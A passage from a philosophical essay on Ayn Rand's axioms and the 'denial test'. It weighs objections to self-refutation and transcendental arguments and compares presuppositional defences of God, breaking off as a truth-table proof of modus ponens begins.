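Most philosophers would accept steps 1 to 3, which lead to the difficulty that Ana and Ben met. Rand differs from the sceptic in what she concludes from it. Agrippa's modes treat a claim without proof as unsupported, but Rand thinks an axiom needs no proof because we have something better, which is perception. Machan, in *Evidence of Necessary Existence*, describes her view as a form of foundationalism. Her foundation is narrow. In an essay published by the Ayn Rand Institute, she warns readers that nothing is self-evident "except the material of sensory perception", and tells them to ask what any other idea depends on. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Self-Evident* (1986) specifies that the given consists of percepts, which are awareness of whole things such as tables, and not of separate sensations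 of colour or pressure. We learn about sensations much later, from science.

This is also why Rand will not say that we *assume* the axioms, which would expose them to Sextus's mode of hypothesis. She says that axiomatic concepts refer to facts of reality, and so are not a matter of faith or arbitrary choice. Galt imagines a man who says that an axiom is an arbitrary choice and that he does not choose the axiom that he exists. Galt says the man has accepted it by uttering that sentence, and could reject it only by shutting his mouth, expounding no theories and dying.

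The account then depends on perception, and Descartes had asked why we should trust perception. Branden answers that we can ask how the senses enable us to perceive reality but not whether they do, because a person whose senses did not do so could never have learned about senses. He defends perception in the same way as Galt defends the other axioms, by showing that the doubter has relied on it. He could not have told the doubter to look and see, because looking is what the doubter questions.

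### What the denier concedes

Under Rand's test, a concept is axiomatic if we observe that we cannot escape it, that it is implicit in all knowledge, and that anyone who tries to deny it has to use it. Lennox gives the usual name for this, reaffirmation through denial.

Peikoff illustrates the test with a short dialogue, which the website Quotewise reproduces. An objector says that the axioms can't be self-evident because people disagree about them. The defender pretends to deny the axioms one at a time, rather than arguing that they are true. Each denial would make the objection disappear, and the objector has to correct him.

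| What the defender pretends to think | How the objector corrects him | Axiom the objector has used |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody disagrees about anything, because nothing exists to disagree about. | All kinds of things exist. | Existence |
| Nobody disagrees, because people are unconscious and hold no ideas. | People are conscious and do hold ideas. | Consciousness |
| People disagree, but perhaps they are all equally right. | Two ideas that contradict each other can't both be right, because A is A. | Identity |

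The objector can't keep his objection without the three corrections, because people can disagree only if there is something to disagree about, they have opinions about it, and they can't all be right. Peikoff concludes that the objector conceded the case as soon as he spoke. He applies the same argument to the more general complaint that believing something doesn't make it true and that one must prove it, because the facts are what they are whatever anyone believes. Anyone who makes this complaint refers to facts, to beliefs, and to facts being what they are, and so relies on all three axioms.

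The dialogue is effective because the objector supplies the corrections himself, as Aristotle's opponent supplies the meaningful word. It works best for the first two axioms. The third row depends on the objector agreeing that contradictory ideas can't both be right, but a dialetheist would agree only that they usually can't.

Peikoff writes that the dialogue does not prove the three axioms true, only that they *are* axioms, meaning that they lie at the base of knowledge and nobody can escape them (quoted in Kinsella 2008, *Quotes on the Logic of Liberty*). He adds that even this proof relies on the axioms, since all argument does, "including the argument that all argument presupposes them". So he grants that the argument is circular, but this does not threaten his case for the axioms, because he justifies them by perception instead. Other defenders of undeniable principles, such as Apel,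 inferred a justification directly from the fact that we must accept them.

Peikoff then imagines an opponent who agrees that he must accept the axioms to be consistent, but asks why he should not contradict himself. Peikoff's only answer is to stop the discussion. He says that nobody can perceive for another person, and that someone whom reality does not convince has abdicated reason. So the Objectivist account gives a separate answer to each of the three questions this subject began with. The axioms are true because they state facts, we are justified in relying on them because we perceive those facts, and argument cannot persuade someone who refuses to accept what he perceives.

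### The stolen concept

Rand and Branden thought that many philosophers who attack reason depend on what they attack in a less obvious way. Branden (1963), in *The Stolen Concept*, takes as his first example the slogan "All property is theft", by the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon:

1. Theft is taking someone's rightful property without the owner's consent.
2. So the concept "theft" depends on the concept "rightfully owned property".
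3. If all property is theft, nobody rightfully owns anything.
4. Then there is nothing for a thief to take, and the word "theft" no longer applies to anything, including property.

The stolen concept fallacy is to use a concept while denying an earlier concept on which it depends. Branden says Proudhon commits it when he claims that property is theft. In Branden's view, Proudhon has no right to the word "theft" because he rejects the idea of rightful ownership, which gives the word its meaning.

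This rests on the Objectivist theory that concepts form a hierarchy, with perception at the bottom. People form their first concepts from things they see, and form later ones from earlier ones. Nobody could arrive at "orphan" without first grasping "parent". Peikoff turned this into a method he called reduction. To reduce the concept "friend", we find the concepts in its definition, such as "esteem", and ask what we had to know before we could understand each one. We repeat this until we reach concepts like "table" that come straight from perception. Branden says that a concept depends on its roots both logically (in its meaning) and genetically (in how people come to have it).

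A statement that steals a concept conflicts with what gives one of its own words a meaning, so the fault would remain even if nobody uttered it. Apel's performative contradiction, by contrast, depends on someone's act of speaking. Every other concept depends on the axioms of existence, identity and consciousness, so Branden thinks that a person who denies them has stolen every word he uses afterwards.

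Branden also applies the charge to the claim that the laws of logic are arbitrary. An arbitrary idea is one accepted by chance or whim rather than for logical reasons. If logic itself were arbitrary, no ideas would be accepted for logical reasons, and calling an idea "arbitrary" would not distinguish it from any other. Branden makes the same argument against calling logic "hypothetical" or "probable", since we understand these words by contrast with "certain". The argument bears directly on the conventionalism that Quine criticised, although a conventionalist can keep the contrast by saying that ideas within a system are accepted for reasons while its basic rules are not.

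The Ayn Rand Lexicon's entry on the stolen concept includes a similar argument against Descartes. It attributes to him the reasoning that people have made mistakes and so may never know what is right. The entry replies that "error" means a departure from the truth, so to discover a mistake, someone must have found out what was correct. It adds that if people could never tell they were awake, nobody could have formed the idea of dreaming. The argument has some force against a sceptic who relies on past mistakes, as Hume did with his merchant's accounts. It has less force against the supposition of a deceiving God, which does not require anyone to have caught an error.

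### Why reason is not an axiom

Although Rand put great weight on reason, she treats "reason" as a complex, derivative concept rather than an axiom. She defines reason as the faculty that identifies and integrates the material that the senses provide, so nobody can understand what it is without first having the ideas of awareness, of things to be aware of, and of identifying what they are. We can perceive a table, but we have to work out that we have a faculty of reason by reflecting on what we do with such perceptions.

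Rand advises judging how rational a philosophy is by its view of existence, identity and consciousness, and ignoring its claims about reason. People who say they are loyal to reason may mean many things, and some of them argue that reason is limited or powerless.

Reason is a derivative concept, so we can check it against something more basic. Ross (1993), in *OPAR, Chapter Five*, explains that Peikoff thinks nobody can prove that reason is valid, since any proof would use reason. Peikoff thinks we can instead validate reason by examining the senses, concepts and logic in turn to show how it is related to reality. He starts with the senses, which he thinks need no argument, whereas Descartes and Reid spoke of trusting or distrusting our faculties as a whole. Peikoff's examination still uses reason, even though it proceeds in parts.

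Branden also argues that "faith in reason" is a contradiction in terms. He defines faith as accepting ideas without sensory evidence or rational demonstration, so we understand faith only by contrast with reason, and reason can't rest on it. But Popper's claim was not about which concept depends on the other. He could have dropped the word "faith" and said that the rationalist makes a decision she cannot support. The more substantial Objectivist reply is that she can support it, because looking at the world gives her a reason to keep looking.

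### Rand and Aristotle

Rand said that she owed a philosophical debt only to Aristotle, and an Objectivist passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints describes her philosophy and his as agreeing on fundamentals. *Reason and Value*, however, classes Rand as a Platonist about theoretical reason. Lennox compares Rand and Aristotle on the narrower subject of axioms, asking what axioms refer to, what they are for, and how we can validate them.

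Rand and Aristotle both regard axioms as truths about everything that exists, not as conventions or laws of thought. Lennox explains that Aristotle insisted on this in response to Parmenides, who had argued that the changing world we perceive is an illusion, and Plato, who had placed perceptible things somewhere between being and not being. Aristotle answered that the senses make us directly aware of what exists, and his defence of non-contradiction was part of that answer. Rand shared his confidence in the senses and had similar opponents in mind.

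Their lists differ, however. Aristotle's axioms are principles, and he thinks that non-contradiction is by nature the origin of the others. Rand starts from concepts, and puts existence and identity first. She credits Aristotle with "A is A", but Lennox observes that Book IV of the *Metaphysics* discusses only non-contradiction and excluded middle. Consciousness has no counterpart among Aristotle's axioms. Pebbles exist but are not conscious, so consciousness could hardly belong to a science of being in general. Rand includes it because it is a feature of everything anyone *knows*. Lennox considers this addition the key to several of her innovations.

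Because she starts from a different point, Rand also avoids Aristotle's difficulty with words such as "red", which do not name a substance. She applies identity to attributes, actions and events as well as to things, so a patch of red is what it is just as a man is. But she keeps something of Aristotle's view. Galt objects to philosophers who say that only motion exists, because motion presupposes a thing that moves. This is close to Aristotle's claim that accidents must belong to something.

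Aristotle emphasises that every demonstration depends on axioms. Rand agrees, but she also thinks people need axioms because they can make mistakes and have to hold their knowledge together over a lifetime. Lennox traces this idea to a notebook of 1934, when Rand was twenty-nine. She wanted to arrange philosophy as a series of theorems from a few axioms, and called the project her "Mathematics of Philosophy". In the same pages she complained about philosophers whose abstractions have no connection with particular things. Her theory of axiomatic concepts let her build on axioms while keeping abstractions connected to particular things, since any perception provides a basis for the most abstract ideas.

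Lennox finds that Rand and Aristotle agree most closely on the denial of axioms. Galt's remark that an axiom defeats its opponents could be a summary of Aristotle's refutation, and New Ideal's *Why Can’t Professional Philosophers Get Rand Right?* says that Rand took her use of the word "axiom" from Aristotle. Rand goes further by explaining how we know the axioms, while Aristotle only implies that we learn them by induction.

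Aristotle has more to offer someone who is honestly confused, because he also tried to resolve the puzzles behind the confusion. In the passage about ending the discussion, Peikoff describes anyone who denies the axioms as evading what is in front of him. That description fits the opponent who asks why he may not contradict himself, but not someone like Aristotle's Heraclitean student, who has looked at the world as carefully as anyone and been misled by an argument about it.

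## What a self-defeating denial proves: objections from 1962 and the Objectivist replies

Peikoff held that anyone who denies an axiom has to use it, but he did not think this proves the axiom true. Apel and others have drawn stronger conclusions from self-defeating denials. From 1962, several philosophers tried to work out exactly what follows from such a denial. Their results apply to every presupposition argument, meaning any argument that defends a principle on the grounds that thought, speech or denial already relies on it.

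### "I do not exist"

In a 1962 article, Jaakko Hintikka asked whether Descartes inferred his existence from the fact that he was thinking. The obvious inference is "whatever thinks exists; I think; so I exist", but Descartes denied that he was relying on a general premise. Hintikka's explanation is that "I do not exist" is self-defeating, because whoever asserts it shows that it is false. On his reading, Descartes tries to convince himself that he does not exist, notices that the attempt defeats itself, and so sees that "I exist" is true whenever he thinks it.

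Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, asks whether "I do not exist" always defeats itself. An eccentric millionaire might record his own will, beginning "Now that I do not exist", and his heirs would hear something true. We can exclude such cases by stipulating that people assert things only at the moment they speak, but Mitton argues that we can then see why the sentence fails. Suppose a stranger on the telephone says that he does not exist. The listener reasons that anyone who makes an assertion exists, that the stranger is making one, and therefore that he exists. She would have reached the same conclusion if he had said that it was raining. "I do not exist" is unusual only because her conclusion contradicts what the stranger said.

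Mitton infers that Hintikka's account depends on the inference it was supposed to replace. Hintikka could answer that Descartes first sees the connection in his own case, without any general premise. But Descartes still has to get from "I am thinking" to "I exist", and Carroll's dialogue suggests that adding a further insight as a premise would not get him there.

If Mitton is right, a self-defeating denial is no better evidence for the thing denied than any other assertion, because the evidence is just that someone has asserted something. Recognising that a denial defeats itself also takes an inference, so a presupposition argument for modus ponens is likely to be rule-circular.

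### Mackie's three kinds of self-refutation

In 1964 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie classified the ways claims can refute themselves. He studied phrases such as "I am shouting that …" and "John knows that …", which turn one statement into another. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, explains the classification and criticises a philosopher who used it.

Pragmatic self-refutation is a conflict between a claim and the way someone presents it. A man who shouts that he is not shouting is wrong, but he could say the same thing quietly and be right.

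Absolute self-refutation doesn't depend on how anyone presents the claim, because the claim cannot be true. Mackie's account covers "there are no truths":

1. Suppose that there are no truths.
2. Then it is true that there are no truths.
3. So there is at least one truth.
4. The supposition implies its own denial, so it is false, and there is at least one truth.

"John knows that John knows nothing" also refutes itself absolutely. People can know only what is true, so if John knew that he knew nothing, he would both know nothing and know something. But "John knows nothing" could still be true, even though John could not know it.

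Operational self-refutation depends on what people commit themselves to when they seriously assert something. If asserting involves thinking, Ana cannot coherently assert that she is not thinking anything, however she says it. But the claim may be true while she is in a dreamless sleep, and Ben can then say so. Brandon notes that Descartes could never coherently assert that he was not thinking, though this was often true during his life and is certainly true now that he is dead.

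| Kind | Example | Could the claim be true? | What follows when someone asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | "I am not shouting", in a shout | Yes, and the speaker can say it quietly | The speaker is shouting now |
| Absolute | "There are no truths" | No | There is at least one truth, as there would be if nobody had spoken |
| Operational | "I am not thinking anything" | Yes, but not while the speaker asserts it | The speaker is thinking now |
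| Operational | "I believe nothing" | Yes | The speaker is committed to believing something |

Only absolute self-refutation proves that a claim's denial must be true. Even then the proof uses logic, because step 4 relies on the law that a statement is true if its denial implies it. That law is one of Quine's decrees.

Ana cannot assert anything without thinking, so her assertion guarantees that she is thinking. But liars assert things they don't believe, so her assertion commits her to having a belief without guaranteeing that she has one. Brandon extends Mackie's account to claims such as "I exist" and "I am using a language". These claims resemble "I am thinking", because anyone who asserts anything must actually exist, not merely be committed to existing.

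The legal philosopher John Finnis used Mackie's work to argue that truth is a good everyone has reason to pursue. In his view, anyone who seriously asserts something implies that it is worth asserting because it is true, so nobody can coherently assert that truth is not worth pursuing. Brandon finds two mistakes in this. Finnis says that an operationally self-refuting claim is inevitably false, but it may be true when nobody is asserting it. He also doesn't say whether he means all truths or only some. A woman who says that her train is late is committed to caring whether that is true, but not how many hairs Napoleon had on his head. So Finnis has shown only that we cannot coherently deny that some truths matter, which nobody had denied.

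Arguments for non-contradiction often have the same gap, because they move from the need to exclude some things to the need to exclude every contradiction.

### Must it be true, or must we believe it?

In 1968 Barry Stroud made an influential objection to transcendental arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* illustrates it with the British philosopher Peter Strawson's argument for the existence of other minds, which runs roughly:

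1. I think of certain experiences as mine.
2. I could not do this unless I could also ascribe experiences to other people.
3. I could not do that unless I had adequate ways of telling, from how people behave, what they are experiencing.
4. So I can know that other people have minds.

Stroud answers that a sceptic can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion, because it would be enough for me to *believe* that other people have minds and that their behaviour reveals them. To reach step 4, Strawson needs the principle that a concept is meaningful only if we have some way of telling when it applies. Stroud finds this principle implausible, and adds that anyone who accepted it could skip the rest of the argument and show only that we understand the words "other minds". The other way to get from belief to truth is idealism, on which how things are depends on how they must appear to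 us. Many scholars think Kant chose idealism. But someone who wanted to show that the world exists independently of our minds would give up most of that aim by accepting it.

The objection does not work against every presupposition argument. According to the encyclopedia, "I think, so I exist" survives it. I could not think without existing, and merely believing that I existed would not be enough, because I would have to exist to believe it. The same reasoning does not save the law of non-contradiction. Even if I cannot argue without treating opposite claims as excluding each other, I only need to treat them that way, whether or not every contradiction is false.

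Stephan Körner raised a different difficulty in 1967. Kant held that we could have no experience without applying concepts such as substance and cause. Körner asked how anyone could show that no other concepts would do. To rule out every alternative, Kant would have to survey ways of thinking that we may be unable to imagine, and he could judge them only with the concepts he already had.

Körner's problem has arisen in logic. A philosopher before 1950 might have argued that nobody could reason without accepting that a contradiction implies everything. Logicians have since built systems without that rule, and people reason in them. We could instead defend only what the different logics share, such as the need to exclude something. That seems safer, though Körner could reply that we have only failed to imagine reasoning without it.

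### Modest versions

In papers from 1994 and 1999, Stroud recommended keeping transcendental arguments but limiting them to the modest aim of showing only that we cannot do without a certain belief. He thinks this entitles us to ignore a sceptic, because nobody could consistently find the belief false. The encyclopedia treats Aristotle's defence of reasoning as an argument of this kind. Someone who asserts that nobody can rationally support any claim takes for granted that rational support is possible.

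The sceptic can avoid this by asking for a proof that deduction always preserves truth, without asserting that it does not. Her request implies some room for doubt, though she cannot describe a situation in which the doubt would be correct. Dismissing her may still be too quick. Robert Stern objected in 2000 that making a belief immune from doubt seems a vice if the belief might be false. We may be unable to think otherwise only because of our own limits.

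Philosophers have not settled how modest these arguments must be. Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, denies that Stroud has shown they must all be modest. He still recommends modesty because, he argues, a transcendental argument is no better than the evidence of the senses for finding out how things are, so we do not need it for that purpose. de Sá Pereira (2022), in *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*, wants to return to arguments about how things are, starting from our awareness of our own existence. That is a sensible place to start, since Stroud's objection has no force there, but it is difficult to get from my own existence to that of anything else.

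Stern's position is close to the Objectivist one, in which we know facts by perceiving them and the denial test plays a smaller role. In 2025, Lennox still describes the test this way.

### What the denial test does for each axiom

Stroud's and Körner's objections help to explain why Peikoff's dialogue works better for existence and consciousness than for identity.

- **Existence.** If someone asserts that nothing exists, the assertion itself exists. A mere belief that something exists would not be a substitute, since the belief would exist too. Körner's objection also fails, because the only alternative to "nothing exists" is "something exists". So the test does show that the axiom is true, at least whenever anyone denies it.
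- **Consciousness.** If someone seriously denies that anyone is conscious, the denier is conscious. We have to be sure that we are dealing with a serious denial, because a parrot can repeat the words. Each of us can be sure of this in our own case.
- **Identity.** Rand took this to mean that nothing has contradictory features. Someone who denies that has to treat some claims as excluding others, but this does not show that no contradiction is true.

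Objectivists also disagree about how the rest of knowledge depends on the axioms. In *The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies*, Volume 23 (2023), the philosophy teacher David Tyson distinguishes deductive foundationalism from a presuppositional kind. He finds both in Objectivism, although Rand explicitly rejected the deductive kind, and he recommends the other. His proposal suits the results of the test, because nobody could deduce much from "something exists", but other claims can still presuppose it.

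### Does the test use the law it defends?

The denial test seems to count a contradiction as a failure. A reader responding to *Objections to the Axioms (Part 4)*, a post on an Objectivist blog, objected that we have to assume the axioms before we can call a contradiction an error, so the answer to those who deny them is circular. Łukasiewicz and Lear raised the same objection against Aristotle.

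*Objections to the Axioms (Part 4)* (2015) gives the standard Objectivist answer, that only a proof can be circular and we validate the basic axioms by perception. The post quotes Peikoff's remark in a lecture course that "A is A" does not depend on consciousness for its truth, though someone must be conscious to grasp it. So people may come to know the axioms in a certain order without having to prove them in that order.

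This answer succeeds in defending the axioms, but only by giving up the test as evidence that they are true. An Objectivist can consistently accept that, but then learns only about the opponent's position when an opponent fails the test.

Some Objectivists want more from the test. Machan calls it an indirect proof because it shows that every alternative to the axioms is incoherent. Like Apel, he thinks the clash is between an action and what makes it possible, not merely between two statements. He is right about existence. To refute "nothing exists", we need only grant that it cannot be true if the denial itself exists, and even a dialetheist would grant that particular case. To refute someone who rejects non-contradiction, however, we have to assume that his view and his practice cannot both be correct, which is a case of the law he rejects.

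Machan defends the law against three critics:

- R. M. Dancy, who wrote a book on Aristotle's argument in 1975, knew of no good reason to deny non-contradiction but thought that one might turn up. Machan replies that such a reason would have to have some definite content, and would therefore be further evidence for the law.
- William O'Neill, in a book on Rand published in 1972, imagined making his denial of the law his "terminal assertion" and then living without logical argument, in something like Zen awareness. Machan replies that O'Neill would still point at one dish on a menu and not another, and be angry if the waiter brought the wrong one.
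- Martha Nussbaum argued that Aristotle shows only that the law is unavoidable within our shared language and ways of thinking. Machan accuses her of confusing two meanings of "outside" our thinking. A fact may be independent of our thought and still be something we can know.

The reply to O'Neill is the strongest, though it has the same limit as Aristotle's example of the man who walks to Megara. The reply to Dancy fails because a claim with definite content need not exclude everything that conflicts with it, though it must exclude something. The liar paradox has definite content, and Priest offers it as a reason for accepting one contradiction. Machan is right that we can know facts that do not depend on us, but Nussbaum could agree and still ask Stroud's question of how we know that non-contradiction is one of them.

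Anthony Flood (1988) makes a more general objection in *Ayn Rand's Use of Retortion*, where "retortion" means turning an opponent's claim against him. If a Freudian argues that all beliefs are rationalisations of unconscious desire, we can answer that his own arguments would then be rationalisations too. But this doesn't show that our own theory of the mind is correct. For that we would need to know that ours is the only alternative, and nobody can know this at the beginning of a philosophical system.

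Flood's complaint is fair when Rand moves from the failure of scepticism to her own theory that we gain all our knowledge through the senses and abstraction. Flood quotes the Christian philosopher John Robbins, who argues that the absurdity of scepticism shows that knowledge is possible, but not *how* it is possible. The complaint is weaker against the axiom of existence, where the axiom and its denial are the only possibilities.

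### Is "A is A" too thin?

In a 1961 review quoted in New Ideal, the philosopher Sidney Hook complained that Rand expected too much from the law of identity. He wrote that logical principles can test only whether our beliefs are consistent, and that liars and paranoiacs can be consistent. Pigliucci accepts that "A is A" is correct but calls it "Logic 101". He suggests that "existence exists" may be a truism, bad grammar like "redness is red", or a declaration that something exists, which no philosopher has ever denied.

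New Ideal answers that Hook misunderstands how Rand uses the law of identity, because she reasons *with* it and seldom *from* it. If a friend has lied to you and you badly want it to be a misunderstanding, you might remind yourself that what he did is what it is. You are then using "A is A" to keep to the facts, not deducing anything from it. This is a good answer to the charge that Rand tried to deduce her whole system from a tautology, and it is consistent with Carroll's distinction between a premise and a rule. But if people only reason with the law, they need other grounds for any substantial conclusion about the world. Rand draws two such conclusions that her critics find doubtful.

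One is that the world exists independently of any mind. Galt claims that nobody could be conscious only of her own consciousness. Pigliucci objects that a being aware only of its internal states is conceivable. He adds that people in complete sensory deprivation are aware only of their own mental states, and that their brains produce vivid hallucinations. The experiments don't settle the matter, because these people had seen the world before they entered the chamber, and Galt's claim is that a mind must be conscious of something else before it can be conscious of itself.

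The more serious difficulty is an ambiguity in "independent". Machan writes that every act of consciousness rests on something that exists independently of *that act*. In his own example, a person reflects that she can read English. Her ability exists whether or not she is thinking about it, but not independently of her mind. So his argument supports the claim that something exists besides the present act of awareness, but does not show that anything exists besides minds.

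The other doubtful conclusion is about causes. Rand called causality "the law of identity applied to action", meaning that a thing acts as it does because of what it is. Pigliucci replies that a law of logic can hardly make anything move. An Objectivist may answer that the thing's nature makes it move, not the law. On this view, if the same match were struck twice in exactly the same conditions and lit only once, it would be acting against its own nature, which is a contradiction.

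This assumes that a thing's nature allows only one outcome. Two atoms of a radioactive element might each have an even chance of decaying in the next hour, and one decays while the other does not. On the usual understanding of physics, the atoms could have been exactly alike, and each has a definite nature that includes that chance. So the law of identity does not rule out chance events. An Objectivist could count everything a thing does as part of its nature. That would protect the law, but we could not use it to predict anything. Kant saw that answering Hume's question about causes takes more than the laws of logic, and Rand's argument does not supply what is missing.

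### Peikoff on analytic and synthetic truths

Critics often call "A is A" analytic, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean and so gives no information about the world. Objectivists reject the division between analytic and synthetic truths. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Analytic-Synthetic Dichotomy* describes the division as false in every variant, and as leading to the dogma that a necessary truth cannot be factual. Peikoff, whose essay on the subject the Institute also publishes, compares the theory to a plague that attacks our ability to form concepts.

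Peikoff's reason comes from Rand's theory of concepts, which holds that a concept means the things it refers to, with all their features, known and unknown. "Human being" therefore means actual human beings, not just a definition such as "rational animal". If so, no truth depends on words instead of facts. "All human beings are rational" and "all human beings have a liver" are both true because of what human beings are.

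Quine also rejected the division, but he concluded that we could in principle revise a law of logic, as we revise physics, whereas Peikoff concludes that the laws are both certain and about the world. In a second essay on Rand, Pigliucci defends the traditional view. He thinks it is obvious that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same thing, and that we can know that bachelors are unmarried without checking. He also counts logic and mathematics as clear examples of knowledge that does not rest on observation. Objectivists deny that anyone has such knowledge.

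Peikoff may well be right that "a leaf is a leaf" is about leaves, since it would be odd if a statement that applies to everything described nothing. Many philosophers outside Objectivism agree that logical truths describe the world. But this does not answer Hook, because a claim can be true of every leaf without helping us tell a real leaf from one in a dream.

### Stolen concepts and borrowed ones

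Branden's charge of concept-stealing relies on the idea that concepts depend on one another in two ways, in what they mean and in how people learn them. Critics think only dependence in meaning can make a statement contradict itself.

How someone acquired a concept is a separate question from what would justify a claim that uses it. A physicist who learned words such as "hard" and "full" from tables may now say that tables are mostly empty space. She has given up the ordinary view of tables that gave her those concepts, and she may be wrong, but she has not contradicted herself. The philosopher Michael Huemer, a sympathetic critic of Objectivism, draws a similar distinction in a passage that the Mises Institute quotes. We learn the words "grandson" and "male" by experience, but we do not need to observe any grandsons to justify the claim that all grandsons are male.

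An Objectivist can correctly answer that Branden's best examples, such as Proudhon's "all property is theft", are about meaning, and the charge succeeds against that slogan taken literally. But the physicist example shows that we need to look at each case. We cannot infer that a philosopher has contradicted himself merely because he once learned his words from things he now doubts.

Machan uses a related argument against scepticism. He says that "appearance" and "reality" define each other, so someone who claims that everything is mere appearance has removed what gives "appearance" its meaning. Paired words do need a contrast, but both sides of it need not occur. "Mortal" has its meaning by contrast with "immortal", yet all human beings are mortal. Perhaps a sceptic can likewise understand "reality" well enough to fear that we never reach it.

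The sceptic can also use concepts she does not accept. To prove that no fraction has a square of exactly 2, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Nobody accuses her of stealing the concept. A sceptic can likewise say, "You believe that you have knowledge, and that knowledge must meet certain conditions. By your own standards, you have none." Hume's rebel, who held a licence from the ruler himself, argued this way.

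The best Objectivist reply is that the mathematician keeps her logic to the end, while the sceptic has to give up everything, including the idea that she has shown something. So the sceptic cannot finish by asserting that we know nothing. But she can finish without asserting anything, and leave us to find the faulty premise in our own beliefs. The stolen concept charge is therefore fair against people who assert that knowledge is impossible, but it does not excuse us from answering an argument whose premises we accept.

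### Illusions, and the step from one table to everything

Since the denial test does not prove the axioms, the Objectivist case depends on perception, and perception sometimes seems to mislead us, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Objectivists answer that the mistake is in the judgement "it is bent", not in the senses, because a straight stick half in water ought to look like that. We correct the judgement with further perceptions, for example by running a hand along the stick. Machan adds that when Rand says consciousness is conscious, she does not mean that it is infallible.

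This is a reasonable account of illusions. Hallucinations are harder to explain, because there is no stick at all. Objectivists can deny that a hallucination is a perception, but the person having one may be unable to tell the difference, so she no longer seems able to simply rely on "I perceive a stick" as a foundation. Machan's Objectivist colleague David Kelley holds that perception is direct and involves no interpretation, and so can serve as a "noncircular" ground for our concepts. Machan writes that, for Rand, all perceptual knowledge is "processed or interpreted". The two views agree if "processing" means only what eyes and nerves do before any concepts are involved. Kelley can then say that processing is our means of seeing the stick, not an obstacle to seeing it. But hallucinations also result from processing, so this does not help to distinguish them from perceptions.

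None of this undermines the axiom of existence, because even during a hallucination the experience exists and someone is having it. Illusions matter when an Objectivist relies on perception as evidence of a world beyond experience.

A more general problem is how one perception can support a claim about everything. Looking at a table shows that this table exists and has a definite shape, but Rand's axioms cover whatever exists, has existed or will exist. Robbins and Flood ask how the senses plus a power of abstraction could yield such universal knowledge. Generalising from cases would not be enough, because the generalisation might have exceptions, and Rand does not regard the axioms as merely probable.

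Machan agrees that we do not collect things that exist and then conclude that existence exists. He says we start from some bit of ordinary knowledge, step back to consider the knowing itself, and remove its particular content. This leaves the form "there is something; it is what it is; I am aware of it", which any content will fit. He says we do this in one step, and he places it between deduction and ordinary induction.

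The description is plausible, and it resembles how Lennox's daughter arrived at "everything is just what it is". But she saw only a tree, a car and a house, and understood that the same would hold of anything. Philosophers who believe in rational insight would call this a good example of it. Rand wanted to do without such insight because she held that all knowledge comes from the senses. Her followers can reply that understanding what we see is part of what perception contributes, and that they need no separate faculty, but then it is hard to see what they are still denying. *Objectivism and the Corruption of Rationality* (Ryan, 2003), a book-length study of Rand's theory of knowledge, is harsher and concludes that the theory is incoherent.

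This gap affects non-contradiction most. We see things that exclude their opposites, such as red leaves that are not also green all over, though nobody sees that no contradiction is true anywhere. Priest sees the same leaves, but his candidates for true contradictions are mainly sentences about truth, which we do not settle by looking.

### The same argument for the Christian God

Some Protestant theologians use presupposition arguments to defend Christianity. Cornelius Van Til, who taught at a seminary in Philadelphia from 1929, held that all reasoning relies on the God of the Bible, including the reasoning of people who deny him. His follower Greg Bahnsen used the argument in 1985 in a public debate with the atheist Gordon Stein. It runs roughly:

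1. When people argue, they rely on laws of logic that are universal and unchanging.
2. Only the Christian God could account for such laws.
3. So an atheist who argues against God relies on God in doing so.

Rand was an atheist, so the resemblance to her argument is awkward for both sides. Robbins, who belonged to a rival school of Christian philosophy, drew a different lesson from it. According to The Atlas Society's *Has Objectivism Been Refuted*, he claimed that all thought starts from something unproved, so we can choose only which faith reason will serve. This is Bartley's "you too" argument again. An Objectivist can answer that an axiom we perceive is not a matter of faith, and a basic belief is indeed different from an assumption.

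*A Systematic Refutation of Objectivism* (2012), a blog post that defends Robbins, goes further and applies Rand's own definition of an axiom. It argues that anyone who rejects an omniscient source of knowledge implicitly assumes one:

1. Someone who does not know everything must get her knowledge from a source.
2. If the source does not know everything either, some fact unknown to it might make any of its claims false.
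3. Knowledge cannot be mistaken.
4. So a person who claims to know anything, including that there is no omniscient source, assumes that there is one.

Step 3 is the weak point. If we know something, it is true, but it does not follow that we can know it only if we could not have been mistaken. A woman can know from the station clock that her train is late, even though station clocks occasionally fail. Someone who rejects that standard can deny that there is an omniscient source without relying on one.

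Philosophers who like some presupposition arguments and dislike others need a way to distinguish them that does not depend on which conclusion they prefer. The objections of Stroud, Körner, Brandon and Flood suggest four questions to ask of any such argument:

1. Does the act of denying the principle require that it be *true*, or only that the denier believe it or act as if it were?
2. Is the principle's denial the only alternative, or are there rivals that nobody has examined?
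3. Can the denier see the connection by considering her own act, or must she first accept a theory about it?
4. Is the conclusion any stronger than the act requires, as when "some" becomes "all"?

"Something exists" passes on all four counts, while Van Til's argument does badly. An atheist who argues needs the laws of logic to hold, but her arguing doesn't show where they come from, so she would first have to accept step 2 of his argument. That step also compares Christianity with every rival. A Muslim could offer the same argument for his own conception of God, and someone else could hold that the laws of logic need no explanation. Van Til's followers say they can refute each alternative as it comes up, but refuting the ones raised so far doesn't show that none remain.

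The same questions apply to Rand's argument. An Objectivist can fairly complain that Bahnsen assumes a theory about what logic needs. But when Galt argues from consciousness to a world that does not depend on any mind, he relies on a theory of consciousness that a sceptic need not accept. The sceptic's act of denial shows only that *something* exists. So Rand's claim that the world does not depend on any mind needs support from perception, as Peikoff said of the axioms themselves, because the sceptic's failure to deny existence coherently cannot support it.

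## Circular justifications defended: Dummett, Alston, Boghossian and Wright, from 1973

Anyone who denies that anything exists refutes himself by making the denial. Modus ponens cannot be defended this way because it is a rule, not a statement, and a person can refuse to infer by it, as Carroll's Tortoise did, without asserting anything false. Philosophers who want to justify the basic rules have therefore gone back to proofs like the ones Ana offered Ben, which use a rule to prove that same rule sound. Since 1973 several of them have argued that this circularity is less harmful than it seems.

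### The truth-table proof

The usual proof that modus ponens is sound starts from the truth table for "if", on which "if A then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. Gullberg and Lindström (2007), in *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference*, write it out in seven lines:

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is true, and "if A then B" is true. | supposition |
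| 2 | A is true. | line 1 |
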